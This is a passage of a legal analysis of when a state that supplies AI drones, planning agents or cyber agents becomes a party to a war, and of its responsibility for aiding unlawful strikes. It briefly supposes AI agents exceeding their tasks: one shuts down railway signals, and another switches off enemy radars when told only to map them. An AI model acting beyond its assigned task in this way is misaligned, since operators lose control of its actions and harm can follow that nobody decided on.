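Suppose that the recipient releases all two hundred drones at once over an enemy province, with instructions to disrupt military transport for a month. The drones wait on rooftops, exchange information and decide together when and where to strike. The reply that the recipient chooses the time and place is much weaker here, because its officers have chosen a province and a month, while the supplier's software chooses the time and place of each strike.

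The ICRC would still treat the recipient as the attacker. It says commanders must assess in advance every strike a system might make, over the whole area and period in which it is active. It doubts that anyone could do this for a complex swarm whose behaviour can be predicted only probabilistically, and concludes that such swarms would probably be indiscriminate by nature. Humanitarian law prohibits indiscriminate weapons, so the recipient may break the law by releasing them.

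The supplier may have broken the law too, but Wentker and colleagues note that even an arms transfer that violates the Arms Trade Treaty does not make a state a party. The officers' loss of control does not give control to the supplier, whose officials cannot direct the swarm or find out what it is doing. The supplier's engineers designed the swarm's tactics, which is a larger contribution than teaching it to recognise a truck. But this resembles writing a tactical manual for a foreign army, which is a form of general training. No scholar or state seems to have considered party status on these facts, but Wentker's requirement that a party share in decisions suggests that the supplier is not one. A lawyer who gave more weight to the causal connection than to co-ordination could reasonably be less sure.

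### An AI agent that plans operations

An AI agent can plan operations without attacking anything itself. Suppose the supplier gives the recipient a copy, which the recipient installs on its own computers. One of the recipient's generals tells the agent to cut the enemy's fuel supply before an offensive. The agent proposes which depots to hit, in what order and with which units, and the general approves the plan.

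Sari separates decision-support software from autonomous weapons because at least one human decision comes between the software's output and any use of force. For the supplier, however, an AI planning agent is a harder case than a drone. Wentker writes that military advisers who help plan concrete operations could make their state a party, because their work can be directly connected to harm and can give their state a role in the decisions. A planning agent does much of the same work for a particular attack, so its output is no longer comparable to general training.

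Autonomy also makes it harder to separate supply from closer kinds of help. *Targeting Cyber Arms Dealers Who Directly Participate in Hostilities* (Allan, 2017) describes cases in which a dealer sells a cyber tool to al-Qaeda and has no further involvement, trains its members to use the tool, or supervises its use at their request. Those cases concern when an enemy may attack the dealer personally, but a state supplier's involvement can grow in the same way. Even if a state has no further involvement after handing over an AI agent, the software can train its users and guide them through an operation.

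A military adviser counts towards making the supplier a party because he is its own officer, so what he knows and decides is attributed to the state. If he learns that the general plans to bomb a depot beside a hospital, his government can tell him to object or call him home. When the general uses a copy of the software instead, nobody in the supplier's government knows what he asked or what the agent proposed, and nobody there can intervene. On Wentker's test, the supplier therefore lacks both knowledge of the operation and a share in deciding on it.

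The result should be the same even if a court treated the agent as equivalent to a person. Under Droege and Tuck's rule for lent soldiers, the receiving state would need exclusive direction and control. A copy that runs on the recipient's computers and takes instructions only from the recipient may meet that condition more easily than a human adviser who still reports home. Supplying a hacking agent would lead to a similar result, because Wentker and colleagues do not think that improving another state's general cyber capabilities is enough to make a state a party. The recipient would be the one using them against the enemy.

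This comparison has a weakness, because a soldier on loan can adopt a new commander's aims, whereas the copy may keep the supplier's. Suppose the supplier's defence ministry fears the enemy's navy and trains the agent to favour attacks on ships, and the recipient knows this and agrees. The ministry has arguably taken part in a strategic decision before delivery, but its connection to any particular attack is loose. The connection would be much closer if the ministry had written into the agent a plan to strike three named naval bases in the first week. It would then be hard to distinguish the supplier from a state whose advisers had drawn up the same plan on paper, and under Wentker's test the supplier could well be a party once the recipient carried the plan out.

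## When the supplier stays involved after delivery

A supplier that delivers two hundred drones with a manual and then has no further contact with them is probably not a party to the recipient's war. Few suppliers of AI systems will be able to end their involvement at delivery. Laura Bruun and Marta Bo of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute write in *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026) that many of these products will need constant monitoring, updates and refinement from their makers during use. Armed forces without enough technical staff will also rely on the maker's advice while they are fighting.

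Suppliers stay involved partly for technical reasons. As Sari and Evans (2026) explain in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, a model may perform much worse once the battlefield has changed, and the enemy has reason to change it. If enemy soldiers hang nets over their trucks, for example, drones that used to hit the trucks may start to miss. Artillery shells do not have this problem. Some models are also too large for the recipient's computers, so someone else has to run them.

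A supplier's support after delivery can be trivial or come close to running the war. The table applies Wentker's test to seven kinds of support in a war between states, assuming that the supplier's own officials or soldiers do the work. No court has ruled on any of these cases, so the answers are inferences.

| What the supplier does | Direct connection to harm | Share in decisions | Knowledge | Party? |
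| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sends routine software patches | No | No | That the drones are in use | No |
| Retrains the model on combat footage | Weak | Usually small | How the drones perform in general | Probably not |
| Builds target libraries from its own intelligence | Yes, if they list particular targets | Yes, if both states choose the entries | Which targets are on the list | Probably, for particular targets; no, for types of target |
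| Runs the model on its state servers | Yes, if the model confirms targets during attacks | Small, if no official takes part | What the servers are for | Unsettled |
| Has its soldiers plan the missions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approves or vetoes each strike | Yes, if it checks the target | Yes | Yes | Probably, if it checks the target |
| Has its own forces run an AI agent against the enemy | Yes, if the agent causes harm or forms part of an attack | Yes, if agreed with the recipient | Yes, unless the agent exceeds its task | Yes |

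On the narrow view, only the situation in the last row could make the supplier a party to the war, because in the others the recipient's forces still carry out the attacks.

### Patches and retraining

Suppose the drones drift off course in fog and the supplier sends a patch that corrects their navigation. This does not make the supplier a party to the war, because the patch keeps the weapon working, much as a spare part would, and harms nobody until the recipient launches a drone.

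Russian officials have taken a wider view of maintenance. In early 2023 Dmitry Polyanskiy, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, said he would consider Poland involved if fighter jets took off from Poland, flew into Ukrainian airspace and returned to Poland for maintenance. *Militärische Unterstützung der Ukraine* (2023), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), recounts his remarks. The repairs are a weaker reason to consider Poland involved than letting jets take off from its territory to fight. The paper also quotes a very broad definition, under which the systematic or substantial supply of war materials makes a state a party. That definition would cover the patch, but it would also have made most of Europe a party to the war in Ukraine, and few lawyers accept it.

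Retraining is a closer case. Every evening the recipient uploads footage of the day's strikes. The supplier's engineers mark the trucks that the drones missed and send back a corrected model by morning, only hours before the next attack. Wentker and his Chatham House colleagues treat closeness in time to the harm as relevant, and the German paper reports a prevailing view that makes it a requirement.

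But the new model is not tied to any particular attack, and the engineers do not know where the drones will fly. Their work is still closer to teaching gunners than to picking targets, so the supplier is probably not a party under Wentker's test. A lawyer who applied the ICRC's approach by analogy might disagree, because an update that defeats a new kind of camouflage overnight could directly affect the enemy's ability to fight. The argument that the supplier is a party would also be stronger if its staff and the recipient's met each evening to decide which enemy vehicles the next version should find.

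Automating the process would not help the supplier much. If the footage went straight into training without an engineer looking at it, the government would take less part in decisions but would still know what it had built the process to do.

### Target libraries and the sinking of the Moskva

A target library is the stored data that a weapon compares with its sensor readings. An entry might describe a type of vehicle, for example by giving the radar signature of a particular model of air defence launcher, or it might identify a single launcher that a satellite photographed behind a certain farm on Tuesday. The first kind is general information about the enemy's equipment, and Wentker and colleagues do not think supplying it can make a state a party. The second is targeting intelligence, for which the best precedent comes from Ukraine.

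In April 2022 Ukraine sank the Moskva, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. By early May, Ukrainian officials also claimed to have killed at least 12 Russian generals, according to Axios' *Pentagon denies U.S. is providing Ukraine intel to kill Russian generals* (2022). American news organisations reported that US intelligence had helped with both. According to Wentker's account of the reports, the United States and other NATO members uploaded intelligence to a portal that Ukraine could read in real time, sometimes to confirm a location Ukraine had asked about and sometimes to point out a new target.

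The Pentagon disputed this account. Its spokesman, John Kirby, said on 5 May 2022 that the United States gave Ukraine battlefield intelligence to help it defend itself. He denied that the United States gave the locations of senior commanders or would "participate in the targeting decisions of the Ukrainian military". Kirby added that the Ukrainians had far more information than the Americans, as The Week's *Pentagon* reports. Another official told ABC News, in a report reprinted by the Lobo Institute, that the United States shared the movements of Russian units and command posts but not of individual leaders.

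This distinction matters less in law than in politics. A command post is a specific military target whether or not a general is inside, and generals are often in command posts. If the United States gave Ukraine the location of a command post, knowing that Ukraine would shell it, the United States helped to locate a target. The US denial that it took part in targeting decisions is more important, because it concerns the second half of Wentker's test.

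Wentker thinks there is a good case, on the reported facts, that the United States met the conditions for being a party. The German parliament's research service is less sure that the United States had the required knowledge. Ukraine always kept the right to decide whether to use a piece of intelligence, so the United States could at most be almost certain that it would, which is a demanding standard. The service accepts that the duty to take precautions when planning an attack may already bind a state that can be sure its intelligence will be used directly for targeting.

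A 2025 New York Times investigation made the factual denial harder to maintain, at least for the later part of the war. Its *Key Takeaways From America's Secret Military Partnership With Ukraine* describes Task Force Dragon, an operation at the US Army garrison in Wiesbaden, Germany, where American and Ukrainian officers set targeting priorities together each morning. The partnership also guided the broad strategy of the war and passed precise targeting information to soldiers in the field. Tristan Ferraro, a legal adviser at the ICRC, has written that states often fight together by pooling military resources through common structures, or even a single chain of command. The joint targeting meetings in Wiesbaden fit that description fairly well.

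If the report is accurate, it is hard to see how the United States was not a party under Wentker's test. Few other governments called the United States a party, but it had kept the arrangement secret, so the silence of the rest does not show that they thought the arrangement fell below the threshold.

If the supplier's intelligence service updates the drones' library every morning with the positions of enemy command posts, and the two governments agree on the list, the supplier is probably a party to the war under Wentker's test. Autonomy makes the case a little stronger because it weakens the research service's objection. A Ukrainian officer could read an American report and decide not to act on it, but once the recipient has launched the drones, nobody on its side reconsiders each entry before a drone attacks. A supplier that went back to providing only general reconnaissance would stop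 being a party if the change lasted.

### A model on the supplier's servers

If the recipient has no computer that can run the model, the supplier may run it in its own defence ministry's data centre. A drone sends an image over a satellite link, the model identifies an enemy truck in it, and the drone receives the result and attacks. Sending that result is part of the attack, just as a telephone call from an intelligence officer at the ministry confirming the target would be.

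Here, though, nobody at the ministry looks at the image. Wentker requires the supplier to be involved in decisions about operations, and an automatic reply is not clearly a decision by the supplier's government. It would more easily count as one if a court accepted Pacholska's proposal to treat military AI as part of the state. Even if no court did, the ministry knows what the servers do. It may hold records of every image, and its staff may postpone repairs to keep the service running during an offensive. Wentker expects lawyers to infer knowledge from facts like these.

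The closest comparison is a state that lends its territory for attacks, which becomes a party or not depending on how involved it is in them. If the recipient rented a locked server room that only its own staff could enter, the supplier would have no part in what the recipient did there. If staff at the supplier's ministry knowingly reserved extra computing power for a planned attack, they would be helping with that attack, and the supplier would probably be a party.

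Lawyers could reasonably disagree about the cases in between. Supplying computing power looks like supplying electricity, which nobody treats as joining a war. But Kuwait and Qatar did little more than lend bases, and the US government still classed them as co-belligerents in a 2004 opinion. A supplier could stay out of the war if its model runs on the recipient's computers but come closer to being a party if the same model runs on the supplier's own computers, because only then does the supplier do something during each attack.

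### Mission planning and the dispute over missiles

Whoever plans a mission for one of the drones draws the search area on a map, sets the hours and chooses what kind of target it may attack. If the supplier's soldiers do this, they take over the decisions that would otherwise make the attack the recipient's. Wentker would then treat their state as a party to the war, as he would if its advisers planned an ordinary operation.

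Russia made a similar argument about long-range missiles. In September 2024 Britain and the United States were considering whether to let Ukraine fire missiles they had supplied at targets deep inside Russia. Putin (2024), in *Answer to a media question*, argued that this would make NATO countries parties to the war because Ukraine could not use the missiles without intelligence from NATO satellites, and only NATO military personnel could "assign flight missions" to them. He called the second point perhaps the key one. Russia's delegation repeated the warning at the OSCE and said Russia was well aware of the role of foreign military personnel in operating the weapons. The United States and its allies authorised such strikes that November. After the first attacks, Putin accused the West of escalating the conflict.

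Putin's second point would be a serious legal argument if the facts were right, because officers who program a missile's target and route are taking part in a particular attack. His first point is weaker, since satellite data can be anything from a general map to the coordinates of one hangar.

But his conclusion does not follow from either point. Whether a state is a party depends on what it contributes, not on which side of a border the missile lands. Ukraine had been firing British and French cruise missiles at Russian forces in occupied territory since 2023, including in Crimea, which Russia claims as its own. If NATO officers had to program every missile, their states would already have been parties. If they did not, permission to fire farther would not have made them parties, because it only removes a limit on what the recipient may do with its weapons.

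Germans had argued about the same issue when Ukraine asked for Taurus, a German cruise missile that steers by geographical data. According to IMI, a German campaign group that opposes militarisation, it emerged in autumn 2023 that Germany would have to hand over this data or have its own soldiers program the targets. Early in 2024, Russia published a recording of a call between senior German air force officers about how Ukraine might use the missile. *Das Kriegskriterium*, from the Bundesvereinigung Opfer der NS-Militärjustiz, reprints a critical report on the recording and says the officers thought ten or twenty missiles could destroy the bridge to Crimea if German data were available. The report treated the supply of that data as a sign that Germany would be at war.

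*Rechtsfragen zum Ukrainekrieg* (2024), a briefing by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), proposed a stricter test based on who had operational authority over the missile's use, including the choice of targets. Germany would be taking part only if its soldiers programmed the target coordinates in such a way that the target's destruction was attributable to Germany. It would not matter whether they did this in Ukraine or at home. The briefing added that even German strikes on military targets in Russia would have been lawful as collective self-defence.

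The German test is narrower than Wentker's. Wentker requires only the soldiers' own contribution to be Germany's conduct, and that contribution must be closely connected to the strike. The German test requires the destruction itself to be attributable to Germany, which it may not be if a Ukrainian officer chose the target and a Ukrainian crew fired. A German technician who only typed in coordinates supplied by Ukraine might therefore make Germany a party under Wentker's test but not under the German one. If German officers had also chosen the route and the target, both tests would probably give the same answer. Nobody had to decide the question because Olaf Scholz's government did not deliver the missile.

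Both disputes concerned missiles that fly to a fixed point. With drones that search for their own targets, the planner sets an area instead of coordinates and knows less about what the drone will hit. This uncertainty does not weaken the case that the supplier is a party to the war, because its soldiers still choose where and when to attack, and it gives them a reason to plan more carefully.

### A veto over strikes

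Suppose instead that the recipient plans every mission but the drones will not take off until an officer of the supplier approves it. She shares in decisions about particular operations, but whether she also contributes directly to harm depends on what she checks. If she examines the images and confirms that the building is an ammunition store, she is verifying a target, and her state is probably a party. If she only checks that the building is not on a list of forbidden sites, she contributes only permission. One could still call her approval an integral part of the operation, since no drone flies without it, but that stretches the idea of a direct connection.

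The closest precedent concerns HIMARS, the American rocket launchers that Ukraine began using in 2022. That summer Vadym Skibitskyi, the deputy head of Ukraine's military intelligence, told The Telegraph that officials of both countries consulted before launches, so that Washington could stop a strike it disliked, but that the Americans did not provide direct targeting information. In September, Russia's UN ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, cited Ukrainian military intelligence when he told the Security Council that Washington was directly involved in coordinating every HIMARS target. The German Bundestag's research service considers Nebenzia's claim to rest on a very broad understanding of participation. But reviewing each strike with the right to stop it goes beyond supplying arms, and under Wentker's test the legal status of the United States would have depended on how closely its officials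 looked at the targets.

Wentker and colleagues do not regard control over a party as a separate way of becoming a party. If a supplier controlled the recipient so completely that the recipient no longer acted for itself, the supplier would be the only party on that side. If the supplier has less control than that, a veto matters only as evidence that it contributes to attacks and shares in decisions about them.

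A supplier that reviews each strike to protect civilians comes closer to being a party to the war than one that reviews none, so a government that wants to stay out has a reason to review less.

### Refusing a strike and switching the drones off

Refusing a strike cannot by itself make the supplier a party on the recipient's side, because a strike that never happens does not harm the enemy. But a refusal can be evidence of the supplier's role in the strikes that go ahead. If the supplier refuses three of the recipient's twenty proposed strikes, it has considered the other seventeen and allowed them.

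A condition that the supplier sets in advance for every operation, such as a ban on firing across the border, may affect the recipient's strategy, but it does not involve the supplier in any particular attack. States often attach such conditions to the weapons they supply, and they have not become parties to a war by doing so. It would also be strange if a state became a party by imposing such a ban and also, as Putin argued, by lifting it.

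Similar questions arise when a supplier retains control, meaning it has the technical means to restrict or disable what it has delivered. If the supplier shuts down the whole fleet because it no longer wants to help, it is deciding whether to support the war, not how to fight it. The United States made a comparable decision in March 2025, when it stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week. If the supplier disables the drones halfway through an attack, it does affect the operation, but in the enemy's favour.

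Wentker requires involvement in decisions, and a supplier that could stop an attack but does nothing is not involved in that sense. The result changes if the two armies have agreed that silence means consent. Suppose each plan appears on the supplier's screen at noon, and the drones leave at midnight unless the supplier objects. An officer of the supplier who reads the plan and does not object has then made a decision about that attack.

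### An AI agent that the supplier's own forces run

The supplier's cyber command might keep its AI agent and run it for the recipient. The supplier's officers tell the agent to get into the enemy's air defence network and shut down the radars ten minutes before the recipient's bombers arrive. The operation is the supplier's own conduct, because its officers started the agent. It also forms part of a particular attack, and the two staffs agreed on the time, so the supplier is a party on Wentker's test. It might be one even on the narrow view, although lawyers disagree about whether a cyber operation that does no physical damage amounts to armed force.

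In 2022 General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, acknowledged that the United States was conducting operations "across the full spectrum" to support Ukraine, including offensive ones, but gave no details. Wentker concluded that such operations could have made the United States a party, but that the public did not know what they did or how closely they were coordinated with Ukraine's. Cutting an army's communications during an assault would have very different legal results from taking down a propaganda website, though both are offensive operations.

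Wentker and colleagues suggest that an operation coordinated with the recipient can be enough to make the supplier a party if the operation itself harms the enemy or forms part of a physical attack.

Defensive work may also make the supplier a party to the war. An agent that removes malware from the recipient's computers harms nobody. But Wentker and colleagues would treat intelligence that lets a partner disrupt a specific enemy attack as directly connected to hostilities. An agent that finds and cuts the control link of an incoming drone swarm seems at least as directly connected.

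Autonomy could change the result if the agent exceeds its task, as the one that shut down the railway signals did. Suppose the officers told the agent only to map the radar network, and it switched the radars off. Wentker writes that a state does not meet his test if it is unaware of what it is doing, for example because of an error. He was not writing about AI agents, but the reasoning fits. The supplier might therefore be responsible for the shutdown without having become a party to the war through it. It would lose that defence if the officers learned what had happened and left the radars off for the bombers, or sent the agent back in, because the state would then be aware of what it was doing.

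### When a company does the work

Much of this support will come from companies. PAX and Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war* documents that some of the largest technology companies have become key suppliers to armed forces. A company's help can make its home state a party to the war only if the help counts as that state's conduct, so the rules on attribution come first.

If the recipient buys a retraining service directly from a foreign manufacturer, the manufacturer's home state has usually only licensed the export. That does not change the state's status, however closely the engineers work with the recipient's army. But if the state's defence ministry hires the same engineers and instructs them to load target coordinates from its own intelligence service, they are acting on its instructions under Article 8, and the ministry is in the same position as if its officers had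 loaded the coordinates.

Contracts will often fall between these cases. A ministry might pay a company to give the recipient technical support for a year and let the company decide what to do each day. The contra cases show that payment alone is not instruction, so the company's daily choices would probably not be attributed to the state. They would be harder to separate from the state's own if officials attended the daily meetings and set the priorities. The company's conduct could also be attributed to the state if the government acknowledged and adopted it, though praising the company would not be enough.

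Advice can very quickly make the supplying state a party to the war. For example, an officer at the front might send a blurred image to the supplier's support desk and ask whether the software has correctly identified a missile launcher, and an engineer might confirm it. If the engineer works for a company acting on its own account, his answer may affect his personal protection from attack but not his government's status. If he works for the defence ministry, a state official has verified a target for a particular strike. A single answer might show too little coordination to satisfy Wentker, but a support desk that did this every night would be hard to distinguish from the targeting cell in Wiesbaden.

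A company's refusal is also its own act, unless the state ordered it. In 2023 Elon Musk wrote that his company SpaceX had turned down an emergency request to extend its Starlink satellite service to Sevastopol, where Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet. This was a private person's decision about a particular operation.

States could take advantage of this by leaving sensitive support to companies. Sari and Evans point out that the law of armed conflict does not require industry to ensure that its products comply with it. Bruun and Goussac (2026), in *Collaboration without over-reliance*, warn that states may depend too heavily on industry to make military AI lawful. When a company's engineers choose what goes into a target library, the recipient has the duty to check the targets, though it may understand the software least of those involved.

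### When the recipient is fighting rebels, or is a rebel group

If the recipient is a government fighting rebels, the ICRC's support-based approach applies directly. Under that approach, supplying nightly lists of particular targets and planning missions would make the supplier a party to the conflict, but supplying software patches would not.

If the recipient is the rebel group, the steps in the table matter mainly as evidence that the supplier has overall control of the group. Patches, retraining and hosting only equip the group, but planning missions or choosing targets with it could give the supplier that control. Even without controlling the group, the supplier could enter a conflict with the government the rebels are fighting if its own forces used an agent to attack that government's systems.

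In February 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion, the German government said Russia was a party to the fighting in eastern Ukraine because it had given the separatists military, logistical and financial support since 2014 and controlled groups there. The German parliament's research service regards that control as the decisive legal difference between Russia's role there and NATO's support for Ukraine. Two suppliers could therefore send the same nightly update, one to a government and one to a militia it controls, and only the second would already be a party to the war.

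## Responsibility for helping, without being a party

A state can help with an unlawful attack without being a party to the war. The strike on the petrol station was the recipient's conduct, but delivering the drones was the supplier's own. The Articles on State Responsibility, the Geneva Conventions and arms export agreements all limit what a state may supply and to whom. Their rules differ mainly in how much the supplier must have known or foreseen.

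### Aid or assistance under Article 16

Under Article 16, a state that helps another state commit a wrongful act is responsible for helping if it knew the circumstances of the act, and if the act would also have been wrongful had the helping state committed it. The International Court of Justice accepted this as customary law in 2007.

A supplier is responsible for assisting only if the recipient commits a wrongful act. If the recipient's soldiers took every feasible precaution and the drone still hit the petrol station, there may be no breach for the supplier to have assisted. But if the recipient is the aggressor, its whole campaign breaches the ban on the use of force, and supplying an accurate drone assists that breach as much as supplying an inaccurate one. Amirfar (2023), in *What International Law Has to Say About Assistance to Russia's War*, applies Article 16 to the drones that Iran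 sent to Russia and thinks Iran could hardly claim to have been unaware of Russia's illegal war. Autonomy makes no difference to that argument. It matters more when a recipient that is lawfully defending itself breaks humanitarian law in some of its attacks.

The help must also contribute significantly to the act, though it need not be essential, according to the summary of the official commentary in the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Article 16 Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*. The drone that carried out the strike easily meets this condition. A model that the supplier later retrained may meet it too, especially if the retraining caused the error.

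Finally, the rule that the recipient broke must also bind the supplier. If a recipient that has joined the Ottawa Convention uses the supplied drones to scatter anti-personnel mines, it breaches the convention, but a supplier that never joined is not responsible under Article 16 for helping with that breach. This condition rarely protects a supplier of autonomous weapons at present, because the rules on distinguishing civilians from combatants and taking precautions are customary and bind every state. It would matter more if states adopted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and some suppliers did not join.

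Lawyers disagree most about the supplier's state of mind. Article 16 mentions only knowledge, but the International Law Commission wrote in its commentary that the state must give its help with a view to facilitating the wrongful act. It added that a state giving material aid does not normally assume the risk that the recipient will misuse it. If intent means wanting the breach to happen, Article 16 will almost never apply to arms supplies, since governments usually want their allies to obey the law. Moynihan (2016), in a paper for Chatham House, argues that a supplier can have the necessary intent, whatever it hopes for, if it knows or is virtually certain that the recipient will use the help unlawfully. The *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (2023) go further and hold a state responsible if it should have known. That standard would suit opaque systems well,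 but it is a proposal by scholars and goes beyond what the commission wrote.

Article 16 covers help to another state, so it does not directly apply if the supplier gives the drones to rebels. According to an analysis on Just Security, governments still face legal risk when they assist armed groups that commit violations. Other rules, including the duty not to encourage breaches of humanitarian law, apply whoever the recipient is.

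### Knowing how often a system errs

A supplier of autonomous weapons may know fairly precisely how often they make mistakes, but not when the next one will happen. In a hypothetical case, tests show that the drones' software mistakes a civilian object for a military one in 0.5 per cent of strikes over open country and in 8 per cent of strikes over towns, where there are fuel tankers and petrol stations. The recipient sends 100 drones over open country and 100 over towns.

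The supplier should expect one mistake in every 200 strikes over open country and eight in every 100 over towns. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in *n* strikes is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the error rate. That is about 39 per cent for the drones over open country and more than 99.9 per cent for those over the towns. The supplier can therefore be practically certain that some drone will hit something civilian, even though a mistake by any single drone over a town is unlikely.

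This certainty is about errors, which are not necessarily breaches. Artillery crews also miss at a fairly predictable rate, and nobody thinks that a state assists a wrongful act by supplying howitzers whose shells sometimes fall short. Humanitarian law sets no fixed limit on how often a weapon may err. The recipient breaks the law if, for example, it has maps of the petrol stations but sends the drones over towns without checking the maps. Responsibility under Article 16 therefore depends on whether the supplier knew how the recipient was using drones with that error rate. If the recipient's generals had announced that they would not check the maps, the supplier would know enough on Moynihan's reading, even if it could not predict any particular strike.

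Autonomy matters here because an army can observe how well its own gunners shoot, but it may have to rely on the supplier to learn how often a model mistakes petrol stations for fuel depots. If the supplier hides the 8 per cent figure, the recipient may launch the drones over towns in good faith and commit no breach, so the supplier would not have assisted a wrongful act. Although hiding the figure makes the supplier more to blame, it would then have a fairly good defence under Article 16, though not necessarily under other rules.

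The example also simplifies how software fails. All the drones run the same model, so if one mistakes a certain type of petrol station for a military depot, the others probably will too. Once the supplier has learned this from the first strike, it can hardly treat the second as bad luck, and delivering another hundred drones with the same model would be much harder to defend. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) argues that targeting errors usually result from a series of linked human and machine errors. An error rate measured on a test range may therefore be a poor predictor of how often errors occur when tired soldiers draw the search areas.

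### The duty to ensure respect for the Geneva Conventions

Common Article 1 of the four Geneva Conventions commits states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the conventions in all circumstances. Lawyers generally accept that it forbids a state to encourage or assist breaches by others. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had violated a similar duty under general principles of humanitarian law, because the CIA had given the contras a manual that encouraged unlawful acts. A planning agent that recommended such acts to a rebel commander would be a modern equivalent, and the state that supplied it could be responsible for doing so even if the rebels' attacks did not legally count as its own.

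In its 2016 commentary, the ICRC reads the article as also requiring states to do everything reasonably in their power to prevent and end violations by others. A state that makes a proper effort and fails has not breached this duty. How much a state must do depends on how serious the violations are, what means it has, and how much influence it has over those responsible. The ICRC regards states that arm or train a party as uniquely placed to influence it. It also thinks that a state must not knowingly contribute to violations, whatever its intentions, which would avoid the dispute over intent in Article 16.

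The United States rejects the wider duty. Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2016 that the United States often urges its partners to obey the law as a matter of policy, but does not think Common Article 1 legally requires it to. Michael Schmitt and Sean Watts, two American scholars, have defended a similar view. The Dutch scholar Frits Kalshoven argued in 1999 that the article's drafters were thinking of a state's duties towards its own people.

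The drafting history favours the narrow reading, and those who support the ICRC mostly rely on what states have done since 1949. Their opponents answer that later practice can change a treaty's meaning only if all its parties accept the change. But the International Court of Justice said in 2004, and again in 2024, that every party to the conventions must ensure that others comply with them, whether or not it is a party to the conflict. The court did not say what a supplier must do in practice, so its statements support a wider duty more than they support the ICRC's full account of it.

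The dispute affects what the supplier must do after delivery. If the recipient keeps sending the drones over towns without checks, then under the ICRC's reading the supplier must at least object, and probably use its influence over future deliveries. Under the narrow reading, it must not encourage or assist the practice, but it has no duty to stop it.

### The Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty regulates the decision to export. Article 6 forbids a state from authorising a transfer if it knows at the time that the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity, grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, attacks directed at civilians, or other war crimes defined in treaties it has joined. If Article 6 does not forbid the export, Article 7 requires the exporting state to assess the risk that someone could use the arms to commit or facilitate a serious violation of humanitarian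 law or human rights law, among other harms. The state must also consider ways to reduce that risk, and it may not authorise the export if an "overriding" risk remains.

The treaty covers only some autonomous systems. It lists categories of weapons, such as tanks, combat aircraft, warships, missiles and small arms, and does not mention autonomy. A large armed drone probably falls within these categories. A small quadcopter that crashes into its target may not, because the treaty's minimum definitions rely on a UN register that describes missiles as having a range of at least 25 kilometres.

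Software is not on the treaty's list. Article 4 extends the treaty to parts and components, but only if the exporter supplies them in a form that makes it possible to assemble a listed weapon. A targeting model that arrives inside a missile is covered along with the missile, but the same model sent a month later as an update probably is not, and neither is a planning agent installed on a general's computers. National and regional rules can fill this gap. For example, the EU's Common Position on arms exports applies to a military list that includes specially designed software, and it requires member states to refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the recipient might use the item in serious violations of humanitarian law.

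Many important suppliers are also outside the treaty. Russia and Iran have not signed it, and the United States signed it in 2013 but announced in 2019 that it did not intend to become a party.

### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The recipient must review the drones before adopting them and cannot simply rely on the supplier's review. A supplier that develops the drones for its own army must also review them. It is less clear whether a supplier must review a weapon it makes only for export, and the article contains no rule on what a state must do about the buyer's likely use.

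A review normally considers how an army expects to use the weapon, not every way someone could misuse it. For an autonomous weapon, the expected use is difficult to separate from the place, because a system that is lawful over open country may be unsuitable over a town. The ICRC's guidance also calls for a new review when a state modifies a weapon in a way that alters its function, and an update that changes what a drone attacks alters its function. No ministry could carry out a full legal review of nightly updates, but it could approve in advance the kinds of change that engineers may make without one.

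A review also means that once the supplier's lawyers have read a test report showing an 8 per cent error rate over towns, the government cannot plausibly claim ignorance. If responsibility requires actual knowledge, a careless government therefore has a small advantage over a careful one. The *Guiding Principles* would remove that advantage, because under them it is enough that the careless government should have known.

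The table shows how these rules apply to a supplier that knows the drones' error rates and knows that the recipient sends them over towns without checking its maps. The supplier and its export are assumed to fall under each rule.

| Rule | What the supplier must know, intend or foresee | Result for this supplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 16, requiring a wish to help with the breach | It knows the circumstances and wants to facilitate the breach | Probably not responsible |
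| Article 16, as Moynihan reads it | It is virtually certain of the unlawful use | Probably responsible |
| Guiding Principles | It knew or should have known | Responsible |
| Common Article 1, as the ICRC reads it | The violations are foreseeable | Must act to prevent them |
| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 6 | It knows that the recipient would use the arms in one of the listed crimes | Ban may not apply, because careless attacks are not always crimes |
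| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 7 | An overriding risk of serious violations remains | Probably must refuse the export |
| EU Common Position | There is a clear risk of serious violations | Probably must refuse the licence |

### How courts have treated arms exports

The recent cases about arms exports all concern Israel's war in Gaza and ordinary weapons.

In March 2024 Nicaragua sued Germany at the International Court of Justice, alleging that German support for Israel, including arms, breached the Genocide Convention and humanitarian law. It asked for an emergency order to stop the supplies. On 30 April 2024 the court refused by 15 votes to one. It noted that the value of the licences Germany had granted had fallen from about €200 million in October 2023 to about €1 million in March 2024, and that few of them were for weapons of war. But it declined Germany's request to dismiss the case,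 and reminded all states of their obligations when they transfer arms to a party to a conflict. The court did not decide whether Germany had broken the law, and set deadlines for written arguments that ran until July 2026.

The British government concluded in September 2024 that there was a clear risk that Israel might use some British exports in serious violations. It suspended about 30 licences but exempted F-35 fighter jet parts supplied to a shared international pool, because it thought stopping their supply would disrupt the whole F-35 programme. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exemption. The High Court dismissed the claim in June 2025, holding that such a sensitive decision was for ministers who answer to Parliament. In November 2025 the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal.

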